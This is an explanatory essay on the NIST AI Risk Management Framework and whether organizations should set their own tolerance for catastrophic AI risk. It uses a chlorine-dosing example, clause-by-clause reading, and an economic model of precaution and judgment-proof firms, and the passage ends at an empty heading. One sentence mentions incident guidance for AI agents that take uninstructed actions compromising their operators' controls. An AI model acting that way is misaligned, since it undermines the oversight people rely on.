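# Who sets the limit on catastrophic AI risk: organizational risk tolerance and harm to the public

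## Risk tolerance and harm that falls on outsiders

Risk tolerance is the level of risk, combining likelihood and severity, that someone is prepared to accept. Every organization that builds or uses artificial intelligence has one, even if nobody has written it down, because putting a system into use means accepting some chance that it will do harm. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lets each organization set its own level.

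Letting an organization set its own risk limit raises few objections when it is risking its own money or reputation. The worst AI accidents, however, would mostly hurt people who are not the responsible company's owners, employees or customers. One can therefore argue that a framework based on the organization's own limit will give catastrophes too little weight, and that someone outside the organization should set the limit or the law should impose a duty to the public.

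### The basic terms

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls how much chlorine goes into a city's drinking water. (All the figures here are made up.)

Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an overdose that would poison 500 people, the simplest way to combine the two figures is to multiply them, which gives an expected 0.5 poisonings per year. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of poisoning 500,000 people gives the same result, but many people would not find the two risks equally acceptable. A risk limit can therefore set a maximum likelihood for each level of severity, instead of a single maximum for the product of the two. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that covers basic concepts, describes risk as a "composite measure" of probability and consequence but doesn't specify a formula.

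The company's directors might decide to sell the system so long as the yearly chance of an overdose stays below 1 in 10,000. That figure is an organization-set risk tolerance, because the directors of the company creating the risk chose it. A state water regulator might forbid any system with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000,000, which would be an externally set tolerance. Both tolerances can apply at once, but the regulator's changes the company's behavior only where it is stricter than the directors' own.

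Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose engineers add a sensor that shuts off the pump when chlorine rises too high, and this cuts the chance of an overdose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. The residual risk is then a 1 in 20,000 chance of poisoning 500 people, and this is the figure to compare with a tolerance. It is within the directors' tolerance but fifty times the regulator's limit, even though the directors and the regulator agree about the engineering.

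Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a thousand or more deaths, or comparable damage. A faulty software update that overdosed the water of two hundred cities on one night could easily cause that much harm. The cut-off is a convention, and other writers use a different number or none. NIST, for example, refers to "catastrophic risks" without attaching a number. A promise to prevent catastrophes means little unless the reader knows how many deaths count as a catastrophe, so anyone comparing two frameworks should check their cut-offs first.

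An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and are not paid or charged for it. Residents poisoned by the chlorine bear such a cost, because they did not choose the software and nobody paid them to bear the risk. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a town downstream gets cleaner river water without paying for it.

### The NIST framework and its users

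A risk management framework is a set of steps and responsibilities for finding risks, judging how serious they are, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the response worked. An organization can faithfully follow a complete framework even if neither sets a figure for how much harm is too much.

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Congress directed it to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and it released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Use is voluntary, and NIST has no power to punish a company that ignores its advice on AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as intended for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The same document therefore has to serve both a clinic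 buying scheduling software and a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The framework has four core functions, which NIST calls Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organization and covers matters such as who is accountable for AI risk, what policies staff must follow and how they can raise a concern. The other three apply to particular systems. Under Map, the water company would first work out where its product runs, who drinks the water and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it would test how often the dosing fails and how badly. Under Manage, it would decide which failures to fix first and whether the residual risk is low enough to keep selling the product. That last decision requires a risk tolerance, which NIST does not prescribe.

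The framework also comes with a playbook that suggests actions for each function and "profiles" that adapt the functions to a particular setting. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, for a profile on critical infrastructure, which would cover systems much like the chlorine controller. According to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* at its online resource center, a profile reflects the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of whoever applies it, so here too the user sets the limit.

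It is hard to know how many organizations follow the AI RMF, since nobody has to register. The closest thing to a count is a survey in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. In 2025, 33% of respondents named the framework as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, compared with 36% for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 60% for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A company can name a framework as an influence while adopting very little of it.

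Legislators have also used the AI RMF. Colorado's original AI Act, since repealed and replaced, required businesses that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. A business could show such care by running a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. A voluntary document can acquire legal force this way, because once a statute refers to it, what NIST left to the organization's discretion becomes part of what a court would accept as reasonable care.

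### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising the framework and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published the new version. Its main AI RMF page describes version 1.0 as "being revised", and its AI resource center carried a similar notice until at least late August 2026. Version 1.0 is therefore the text to work from, but anyone relying on its wording should first check for a replacement.

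Only part of what the revision will change is public. According to NIST, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not change who sets the risk tolerance. In the roadmap that accompanied version 1.0, NIST did list guidance on "reasonable risk tolerances" among its top priorities, but it planned to identify methods that organizations could use to develop a tolerance, which would still have left the choice to them.

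Under Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on October 2, 2026, federal agencies have begun writing "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, explains in a footnote to its guidance for bank examiners that the new term covers the same ordinary AI systems as the old one and does not imply a machine more capable than people. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page, which the agency modified on September 30, 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

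### An idea from the management of organizations

Much of the vocabulary in NIST's approach comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and in particular from ISO 31000, its general guidelines on risk. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), applies to any kind of organization and any kind of risk.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any departure, good or bad, from what one expected. A firm that expects to sell 10,000 units but might sell 5,000 or 20,000 faces risk in both directions. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes opportunities, but narrower in one respect because it begins from somebody's objectives. The standard's stated scope is "managing risk faced by organizations", so the natural reading is that the objectives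 are the organization's.

ISO also defines risk management in terms of the organization, as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", and NIST quotes this definition word for word in the AI RMF. ISO's definition of a consequence matters as much, though NIST does not repeat it alongside the other. A consequence is the outcome of an event "affecting objectives". Applied strictly to the water company, this definition counts an illness in the city through its effect on the company's aims. The illness counts directly if one of those aims is that nobody should fall ill, but if the aims are revenue and growth, it counts to the extent that it threatens them.

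ISO 31000's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect, so it covers the residents, and managing risk under the standard includes dealing with stakeholders. The standard also doesn't restrict which objectives an organization may adopt, but the organization decides which ones to adopt.

NIST kept the organizational idea of risk management but broadened the harms it considers to include those to individuals, communities, society and the planet. Under the AI RMF, a single organization therefore makes decisions about risks that could harm anyone.

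### Risk to a company and risk from a company

The older idea works well for its original purpose. In October 2026 NIST issued a draft guide to managing technology risk across an enterprise, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), which places technology risks in the context of an organization's "broader mission and business objectives". According to the accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide offers a way to express such risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". Executives could then compare a possible data breach with a possible strike at a supplier and divide the budget sensibly between them. Banking guidance takes a similar approach. The OCC tells examiners that AI can add to a bank's existing operational, compliance and credit risks, and that a bank does not have to define a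 separate appetite for AI risk.

This mostly concerns risk to the organization, which can differ greatly from the risk the organization poses to others, as the chlorine example shows. After an overdose, the company would lose the city's contract and probably others. It would have to pay lawyers, settle claims, and perhaps pay a fine, and its share price would fall. Residents would fall ill and some would die, hospitals would fill up, and the city would have to find another source of water. The company's total losses and the city's could differ many times over.

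Lawsuits, fines and departing customers turn part of the residents' loss into a loss for the company, and a company that expects them has a selfish reason to be careful. How much of the harm the company bears depends on the law, on how easily victims can prove what happened and on how much the company owns. It might bear most of the harm from an ordinary accident if the cause is known and the company is solvent. A framework that covers only financial, mission and reputational effects will include only the harm that becomes a loss for the company.

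### The argument in four premises

The case against leaving the limit to the organization has four premises.

1. **The organization sets the limit.** Under frameworks such as the AI RMF, the body whose activity creates the risk also decides how much residual risk is acceptable. This is a claim about what the documents provide and about how far other laws already constrain the choice.

2. **The organization bears only part of the harm.** Some of the damage from an AI catastrophe would reach the company as lost business, legal claims or penalties, and the remainder would be an externality. The claim is one of fact, and the share could differ a good deal between a small accident and a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

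3. **The organization therefore accepts more risk than the public would.** To get here from the premises about limits and harm, one has to assume that organizations weigh mainly the losses that reach them. One also needs some idea of what level the people exposed would accept, which nobody can read off a company's accounts.

4. **The public therefore needs an outside limit or a duty.** An outside limit is an externally set tolerance, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. A duty is a legal obligation that the company owes to the people it puts at risk, whether or not anyone has fixed a number. Liability and compulsory insurance would work differently again, by leaving the decision with the company and sending it more of the bill.

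## Reading a framework for whose harm counts and who sets the limit

Of the four premises, the claim that the organization sets the limit is the easiest to check, because the evidence is in published documents. But a careless critic of the AI RMF can stop reading at the words "organizational risk tolerance", and a careless defender can stop at "society" and "the planet". Four questions make this kind of selective reading harder, and they work for any risk framework.

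1. Whose harm counts? The answer is usually in the definition of harm or impact, or in a list of who can suffer it.
2. Whose objectives define risk? If risk means a threat to the organization's goals, harm to anyone else matters only through its effect on those goals.
3. Who sets the tolerance? Look for the person or body that picks the level, and for anything that narrows the choice.
4. What happens when the risk exceeds the tolerance? A good answer covers who decides that it has, what they must then do and whom they must tell.

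A framework can do well on one question and badly on another. The chlorine company could adopt a policy that counts every poisoned resident and still let its sales director decide how many poisonings are acceptable.

The AI RMF is also hard to interpret because NIST wrote nearly all the numbered clauses under its four functions, such as Govern 1.3, in the passive voice. Something "is determined" or "is documented", and the reader has to work out from other passages who does it. Much of the disagreement about the framework is about who that unnamed actor is.

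### Harm to society and the planet

The AI RMF does well on the question of whose harm counts. Under Map 1.1, an organization documents its system's possible effects on society and the planet as well as on itself. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and size of each effect it has identified, using evidence such as past incidents and feedback from outsiders. To follow these clauses properly, the water company would have to include effects on the residents.

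Other passages in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also show that NIST considered the public. In the part on safety, NIST gives the most urgent priority to any risk of serious injury or death, and it doesn't make this conditional on the organization's agreement. It borrows from ISO's standard on social responsibility the idea that an organization is responsible for how its decisions affect society and the environment. In an appendix, NIST warns that AI risks can be "bigger than an enterprise".

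### The clauses on mission and tolerance

The answers to the other questions are less reassuring. The table paraphrases the main clauses from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out its four functions, and adds "the organization" as the subject where the original omits it.

| Clause | What the organization does | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Decides how much risk management it needs | Its own risk tolerance |
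| Govern 1.4 | Sets up its risk management process through transparent policies and controls | Its own risk priorities |
| Map 1.3 | Documents its mission and its goals for AI | Its own aims |
| Map 1.4 | Defines the system's business value or business context | Its own aims |
| Map 1.5 | Determines and documents its risk tolerances | Its own judgment, within any outside rules |
| Map 3.2 | Examines the costs of errors, including costs other than money | Its own risk tolerance |
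| Map 5.1 | Estimates the likelihood and size of each identified impact | Past use, incident reports, outside feedback and other data |
| Govern 5.1 | Collects, weighs and uses feedback on harm to individuals and society | People outside the team that built or deployed the system |

NIST's definition of risk, unlike ISO's, does not mention anybody's goals. But NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". *MAP-1.5 Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented*, a myctrl.tools page that appears to reproduce NIST's playbook, similarly describes tolerance as the risk an organization will accept while conducting its mission and carrying out its strategy. So the company measures the harm to the city in full, and then judges whether that harm is acceptable given what the company wants to achieve.

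An organization uses its risk tolerance to judge whether the measured risk is acceptable and, under Govern 1.3, to decide how much risk management to do. Under Measure 1.3, it consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Directors with a high risk tolerance could therefore conclude that the chlorine controller needs only light testing and no meeting with residents, and so never learn that the residents object to the tolerance.

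These clauses reflect the sensible idea that effort should be proportionate. A spam filter, for example, shouldn't require a public meeting. But the size of the possible harm would be a better basis for setting that effort than the organization's willingness to accept the harm.

Map 3.2 is ambiguous. NIST wants costs examined "as connected to organizational risk tolerance", which could mean that the company should compare all costs with its tolerance, or that it need only examine costs relevant to that tolerance. The clause also doesn't specify whose costs these are. The milder reading fits better with Map 5.1. A drafter could settle the matter by adding "including costs to people outside the organization".

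Under Govern 5.1, the main channel for outside opinion, feedback must come from people external to the *team* that developed or deployed the system, so colleagues in another department of the water company would qualify. NIST does name the people at risk in Measure 3.3, which gives end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. The residents can therefore complain about a running system, but they have no say in the tolerance that allowed the company to switch it on.

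A company could also skip Govern 5 and still accurately say it uses the AI RMF, because NIST notes that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that some organizations may select from its categories.

### Existing rules come first

NIST's passage on risk tolerance is the best counterargument to the claim that the organization sets the limit. NIST tells organizations to follow existing regulations and guidelines on tolerance, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves only where no established guidelines exist. It adds that communities and policy makers can influence tolerances through the policies and norms they establish.

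This could settle which limit applies to the chlorine controller, because a company that follows the AI RMF would adopt the state water regulator's limit instead of the directors' looser one. The premise that the organization sets the limit therefore holds under the AI RMF only where nobody else has set one.

How reassuring this is depends on how many gaps the existing rules leave. The rules NIST has in mind come mostly from sectors and professions, and a general-purpose model used for medicine, programming and chemistry belongs to no single sector. NIST also counts "organizational" requirements among the existing rules, so a company's own earlier policy could qualify. The word "reasonable" implies that a tolerance could be unreasonable, but NIST does not appoint anyone to judge that.

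In the same passage, NIST concedes that there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" as long as the difficulties of specifying AI risk tolerances remain unresolved. An organization that cannot justify any particular tolerance for a catastrophe might be in one of those contexts. If so, completing the framework's paperwork would not show that its system is safe to release.

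### Who can have a risk tolerance

NIST adapted its definition of risk tolerance from ISO Guide 73, a 2009 risk management vocabulary, with one seemingly important change. The ISO definition, reproduced in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon under *Risk tolerance*, refers to an "organization's or stakeholder's" readiness to bear risk. The AI RMF replaces "stakeholder's" with "AI actor's". The water company's residents are stakeholders, but they may not be AI actors.

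NIST may have excluded the public from its definition of risk tolerance. The main text takes its definition of AI actors from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which limits the term to those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". People who only drink the water do not play such a role. ISO had already removed outsiders in a 2016 standard on offshore oil and gas installations, which repeated the Guide 73 definition but dropped "stakeholder", leaving only the organization. Credo AI's *Risk tolerance*, a glossary entry from a company that sells AI governance software, attributes the "stakeholder" wording to NIST, so an early draft of the AI RMF may have kept ISO's term.

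But NIST's definition of tolerance refers the reader to Appendix A, which lists affected individuals and communities, including those who never interact with the system, and the general public under the heading "Additional AI Actors". By that list, the residents are AI actors and can have a risk tolerance of their own. The appendix is not quite consistent, because it then says the public may provide "the motivation for actions taken by the AI actors", which treats the public as separate from those actors. Still, given the list, the changed word does not prove that NIST excluded the public.

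A better criticism is that none of the four functions calls for finding out the residents' risk tolerance. Map 1.5 covers only "organizational" tolerances. In both versions, the definition of risk tolerance also fits bystanders poorly, because it concerns someone who bears a risk to achieve their own objectives, which describes directors who want to sell software but hardly describes a person filling a kettle.

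NIST could have used another US government definition. The Department of Homeland Security's 2010 risk lexicon, which the IADC page also quotes, defines risk tolerance as the degree to which an entity or a "geographic area" is willing to accept risk. Its sample sentence describes a community whose tolerance may fall after a disaster. Under that definition, a city can have a risk tolerance without having an objective that the risk serves.

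The AI RMF goes furthest in the public's favor where it describes its audience. NIST treats advocacy groups, researchers and potentially affected communities as a separate audience that informs the main one, and writes that they can "designate boundaries for AI operation". This comes close to a risk tolerance set from outside the organization, but the framework's functions contain no matching clause. If these groups did designate a boundary, the framework has no instruction for a company to stay inside it.

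### Who decides that it is time to stop

NIST's strongest sentence on catastrophe is in its discussion of priorities. Where a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's examples of unacceptable risk include imminent harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and cases where "catastrophic risks are present", even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

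Taken alone, the sentence means that NIST sets the limit. A board could not accept catastrophic risk on the grounds that it is comfortable with it, because NIST has already classed such risk as unacceptable. If this reading is right, the AI RMF protects the public much better than its critics think.

NIST doesn't specify how severe or likely a catastrophic risk must be to count as "present". Suppose the chlorine software runs in two hundred cities, and engineers put the yearly chance of an update that poisons people in all of them at 1 in 1,000,000. Read literally, NIST's wording means that a catastrophic risk is present and the company must stop, as must the operator of almost any large dam that uses AI. NIST almost certainly did not mean this, because it says in the same passage that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. But if the company may continue because the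 chance is small enough, someone has decided what chance is acceptable.

The AI RMF does not specify who that is, but the surrounding clauses suggest an answer. Just before the sentence on ceasing, NIST gives priority to the risks "which the organization determines to be highest". Under Manage 1.1, "a determination is made" about whether development or deployment should proceed. Under Govern 2.3, the organization's executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The executives therefore presumably decide both when the condition for stopping is met and when the risks are managed well enough to start again.

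Measure 1.3 makes outside review optional. It provides for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so the internal experts alone are enough.

The rules about whom to tell are similarly incomplete. Under Manage 1.4, the organization documents residual risk for buyers and end users. The water utility and its plant operators would learn that a 1 in 20,000 chance of an overdose remains, but the residents, who neither bought the software nor use it, might not. Manage 4.3 has the organization communicate incidents and errors to affected communities, which would include the residents, but some of them may be ill by then.

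*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), newer guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, goes further on reporting. It is for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and its ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices are voluntary, and they concern incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A company that merely finds that its residual risk exceeds its tolerance has not had such an incident, so the practices don't give it a reason to tell anyone.

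NIST also acknowledges, in a passage its critics like to quote, that organizations need suitable accountability, culture and incentive structures, and that using the AI RMF alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". The passage is about how an organization arranges its own affairs, such as whether senior managers are committed to managing risk, so it would be a stretch to read it as an admission about externalities. But it does mean that a company's adoption of the AI RMF is not fair evidence that the company has good reasons to protect outsiders.

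### A design for federal agencies

The practice of letting an organization's leaders set the tolerance for harm to outsiders predates the AI RMF. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) has senior leaders establish "the organizational tolerance for risk" and communicate it to everyone below them. Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on that tolerance.

SP 800-39 nevertheless covers more than the organization's own losses. Its stated purpose is to manage risk to the organization's operations and assets, individuals, "other organizations, and the Nation". Under the framework, organizations also look for threats that attackers direct *through* them at others, such as an intruder using one agency's network to reach another's. The wording is inconsistent, though, because the step for assessing harm refers only to harm "to organizations". SP 800-30, a companion guide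 on risk assessment, includes a table (H-3) for rating the effects of an event, up to severe or catastrophic.

The AI RMF has ties to this tradition. Its account of negative risk cites Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on federal information, and NIST wrote SP 800-39 to meet the requirements of an earlier version. The AI RMF also refers readers to NIST's security frameworks. NIST drew on ISO for the AI RMF too, so SP 800-39 is only one of its predecessors.

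The structure makes good sense for a federal agency, which is a public body that sets its own risk tolerance under supervision. A public health agency's mission, for example, is to protect the public, so if its outbreak-tracking database fails and lets a disease spread, the agency has failed at its own job. Harm to the nation is nearly the same as harm to the mission. Congress passed the law behind the guidance, the budget office sets binding policy, and inspectors general assess how the agency applied it. Some NIST security standards are also compulsory, and agencies may not waive them.

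A company that adopts the same structure has none of this by default. SP 800-39 is voluntary for private firms, and a company's owners choose its mission. Poisoning a city would directly defeat a health agency's mission, but it would defeat a software company's mainly through lost sales and lawsuits. NIST nevertheless writes "mission/business" throughout the guide, as if the two were interchangeable.

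Agency officials can care more about their budgets and reputations than about the public, and NIST accepts that two agencies may apply the same guidance and reach different but equally compliant results. A company can also write public safety into its mission and mean it. But the company can revise that mission at its next board meeting, while Congress gives an agency its public mission and others check on the agency.

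NIST is still working in this tradition. Witte's draft guide on technology risk across an enterprise also covers AI, and NIST is accepting comments on it until December 7, 2026.

### Putting society into the equation

The mildest remedy is to change the text, and people proposed this before the AI RMF existed. When NIST asked for information to help it write the framework, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, recommended multiplying the probability of an event by its consequence to get the risk:

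R = P × C

Baum mainly argued that C should include consequences to society, not just to the organization. The formula also accounts for unlikely disasters, because a large enough C can make R large even when P is small.

The choice of C can reverse a decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an overdose would cost the chlorine company $20 million and cost everyone, including the company, a total of $2 billion. At a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000, the risk is $1,000 a year if C covers only the company and $100,000 a year if it covers everyone. A backup sensor that costs $30,000 a year and removes nearly all of the remaining risk is therefore worth the money only if C covers everyone.

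NIST's framework addresses much of the problem by counting harm to society. It doesn't require organizations to multiply probability by severity, so an organization can give disasters more weight than that formula would.

Two weaknesses remain. First, Baum concedes that many AI developers are poorly equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of novel or rare events, and may do better to assess the factors that make such events more or less likely. In the example, if the true probability is 1 in 2,000, the risk to everyone is $1 million a year instead of $100,000, and a company that would rather not buy the sensor has a motive to believe the lower figure. Second, R measures the risk but does not oblige the company to reduce it, so the company can calculate $100,000 correctly, record it and still decline to buy the sensor.

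### A scale for harm to society

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, observed in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) that NIST had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance, so they drafted some and offered it to NIST.

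Barrett and colleagues' impact scale closely follows Table H-3 of NIST SP 800-30, with two changes. They replaced "Nation" with "Nation or society as a whole", which suits a company whose product could hurt people in many countries, and added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. An organization can use the scale under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 to rate the effects it has identified.

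A shared severity scale would make it harder for a company to rate a mass poisoning as moderate on the grounds that its insurance would cover the claims, and would let readers compare two companies' assessments. It would also partly define NIST's undefined term "catastrophic risks". But it would not set how likely a catastrophe may be before the company must stop, which is the disputed part of the tolerance.

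Barrett and colleagues deliberately kept their recommendations for version 1.0 modest. They included only guidance that would fit businesses' existing risk management systems without unreasonable costs or limits on beneficial innovation. Those criteria helped make the proposals easy to adopt, but also ruled out anything that would take the decision away from the organization.

They recommended that later work include a separate profile for general-purpose AI, with guidance under all four functions. A Berkeley team published one in November 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025, and anyone planning to adopt it may want to check for a newer edition. The profile goes beyond NIST on Map 1.5 by having developers set limits meant to rule out unacceptable risks, but it still leaves the choice of those limits to the developers.

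### Redrafting Map 1.5

The present clause reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A version written with the four questions in mind might look like this:

> **Map 1.5 (redraft).** For each AI system that could kill or seriously injure people outside the organization, the organization documents the highest yearly probability of such harm it will accept at each level of severity. It counts harm to outsiders in full, whether or not it would have to pay for it. Where a law or regulator sets a stricter limit, the organization adopts that limit. It consults people who would be exposed, records what risk they would accept, and explains any decision to accept more. It names an officer who must halt the system if residual risk exceeds the limit, then inform the people exposed and any responsible regulator.

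The chlorine company might state in its entry that it accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an overdose in one city and 1 in 10,000,000 of a failure in all two hundred. A resident or journalist who obtained the document could then dispute those figures, which they couldn't do if the company had recorded only a "low" tolerance for safety risk.

One drawback of the redraft is that consultation takes time, so the clause covers only systems that could kill or seriously injure outsiders and exempts the clinic with its scheduling software. Another is that the probabilities may be little better than guesses, for the reason Baum gave, and a precise-looking guess can mislead people more than admitting that the probability is unknown. Letting the organization state a range, and requiring it to compare the top of that range with the limit, would help somewhat.

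NIST could go further and put a number in the clause. It cannot penalize anyone for ignoring the AI RMF, so the number would be advice until a legislature, regulator or customer made it binding, much as Colorado's original AI Act rewarded businesses for following the framework as a whole.

Rewording the framework cannot give NIST that power, check the engineers' estimates, or change what a catastrophe would cost the company. In a state with no legal limit, directors could comply with every sentence of the redraft and still choose a much higher risk than the public would accept. Suppose they consult the residents, who would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000,000. The directors could then write down 1 in 100, explain that anything stricter would make the product unprofitable, name an officer to halt the system if the risk ever passes 1 in 100, and keep selling.

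## Testing the claim that an organization's own limit is too loose

Directors who are free to choose a loose limit might still choose a strict one. The claim that an organization accepts more risk than the public would is a prediction about behavior, so nobody can confirm it by reading a framework. Economists can use a standard model of how much a company will spend to prevent accidents to work out when the prediction should hold and how far apart the company's limit and the public's might be.

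### The precaution model

Suppose a frontier developer spends x dollars a year on safety. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is p(x), which falls as x rises. A catastrophe would do total harm H, and the company would bear part of it, h, through damages, fines and lost business. The company's expected yearly cost is

x + p(x)h

and it picks the x that makes this sum smallest. Someone choosing for everybody, the company included, would instead minimize

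x + p(x)H

The numbers in this example are invented. With no safety spending, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and each extra $139 million a year halves it. The chance is therefore p(x) = 0.01·exp(−x/k), where x is yearly safety spending and k is $200 million. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and the company would bear $100 billion of that, roughly everything it owns.

The company should keep spending as long as one more dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. On this curve, an extra dollar lowers the probability by p/k and so lowers the company's expected loss by ph/k. That reduction falls to one dollar when p = k/h, or $200 million divided by $100 billion, and the company stops there. Replacing h with H gives the best stopping point for everyone.

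| | Company's choice | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending per year | $322 million | $1.24 billion |
| Residual risk per year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $200 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly harm to everyone | $20 billion | $200 million |

Moving from the company's choice to the better one would cost it $921 million a year and save it only $198 million in expected losses, so it declines. The same move would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $19.8 billion. No one involved is careless or mistaken about the engineering. If the company followed NIST's framework, it could honestly document a risk tolerance of 1 in 500.

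The two residual risks are k/h and k/H, so they differ by a factor of H/h. In this example the company bears 1% of the harm, so H/h is 100 and the company's limit is 100 times too loose.

That result depends on how risk falls as spending rises, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, the gap would be the square root of H/h, or 10. If no amount of spending reduced the risk much, the company's choice and the public's would leave nearly the same risk, and the only decision worth arguing about would be whether to build the system at all.

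### Why the company bears so little of the harm

The most obvious reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if the harm they cause exceeds their assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either way they lose $30,000.

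Shavell separates two mistakes that follow. One is taking too little care, and the other is going ahead with an activity that isn't worth its risks, as when an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The developer in the example could make the second mistake too. Its safety spending and expected losses come to $522 million a year, so it will launch a product that earns $1 billion a year. But even with ideal precautions, the product costs society as a whole $1.44 billion a year, so nobody should build it if the $1 billion is all the good it does.

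Smaller companies have even less incentive to spend on safety. Shavell proved that injurers with few enough assets take no care at all when they must pay for any harm they cause. In the example, a company with $20 billion or less at stake would spend nothing on safety, because its first dollar of spending would save it less than a dollar.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Meeting the standard frees the company from liability, which is a stronger incentive than a slightly lower chance of paying. But the developer in the example would still break the rule, because complying would cost $1.24 billion a year, while spending less and risking bankruptcy would cost $522 million. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer had about $3.7 trillion at stake.

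Limited assets matter more in larger catastrophes. US agencies value a life saved at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that rate, the $10 trillion in the example corresponds to a million deaths. A thousand deaths, the low end of what counts as catastrophic here, correspond to $10 billion, which a company with $100 billion could pay in full. The judgment-proof problem is therefore severe for the largest disasters, but may not arise for a rich developer if a disaster kills about a thousand people.

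Even a company that could pay for the harm it causes may never have to, because victims must first show who hurt them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, notes that responsibility for an AI system's harm is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, the businesses that deploy it and the users. It adds that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. If the developer in the example expects to escape blame three times out of four, its expected share of the harm falls to $25 billion. It then spends only $45 million a year on reducing the risk, which leaves the risk at 1 in 125.

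Something like this seems to have happened at the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales conclude from internal documents disclosed at trial that, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of detection, DuPont could expect to be better off financially by polluting, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. They reject ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations for the decision.

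Some victims cannot sue because they do not exist yet. This matters little for a disaster that kills many people and then ends, but a great deal for extinction or a permanent collapse. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates that the best level of spending to reduce AI extinction risk in a baseline case is 15.8% of GDP if people care only about themselves, and 29.5% if they also count the welfare of one future generation as large as the present population.

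Competition makes precaution more expensive for the developer rather than reducing h. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. If each dollar spent on safety also loses the developer a dollar of profit to faster competitors, precaution costs it twice as much, and the residual risk doubles to 1 in 250. Much of that lost profit goes to the rival, so that part isn't a cost to the public.

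Economists disagree about whether competition always has this effect. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argued that firms tend to neglect safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs and a low cost for each extra sale, such as the market for general-purpose AI. It gave the example of early airlines, which sometimes skimped on safety to keep fares low. But Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and found that competition generally led those businesses to invest *more* in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider itself could invest too little, because part of the gain from its safety work went to its customers. The model covers ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice about a canceled booking, and expressly excludes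 catastrophes. It is a good reason not to blame competition for every safety failure, but it doesn't show that competing developers will guard against disasters that mostly hurt third parties.

### Evidence from polluting companies

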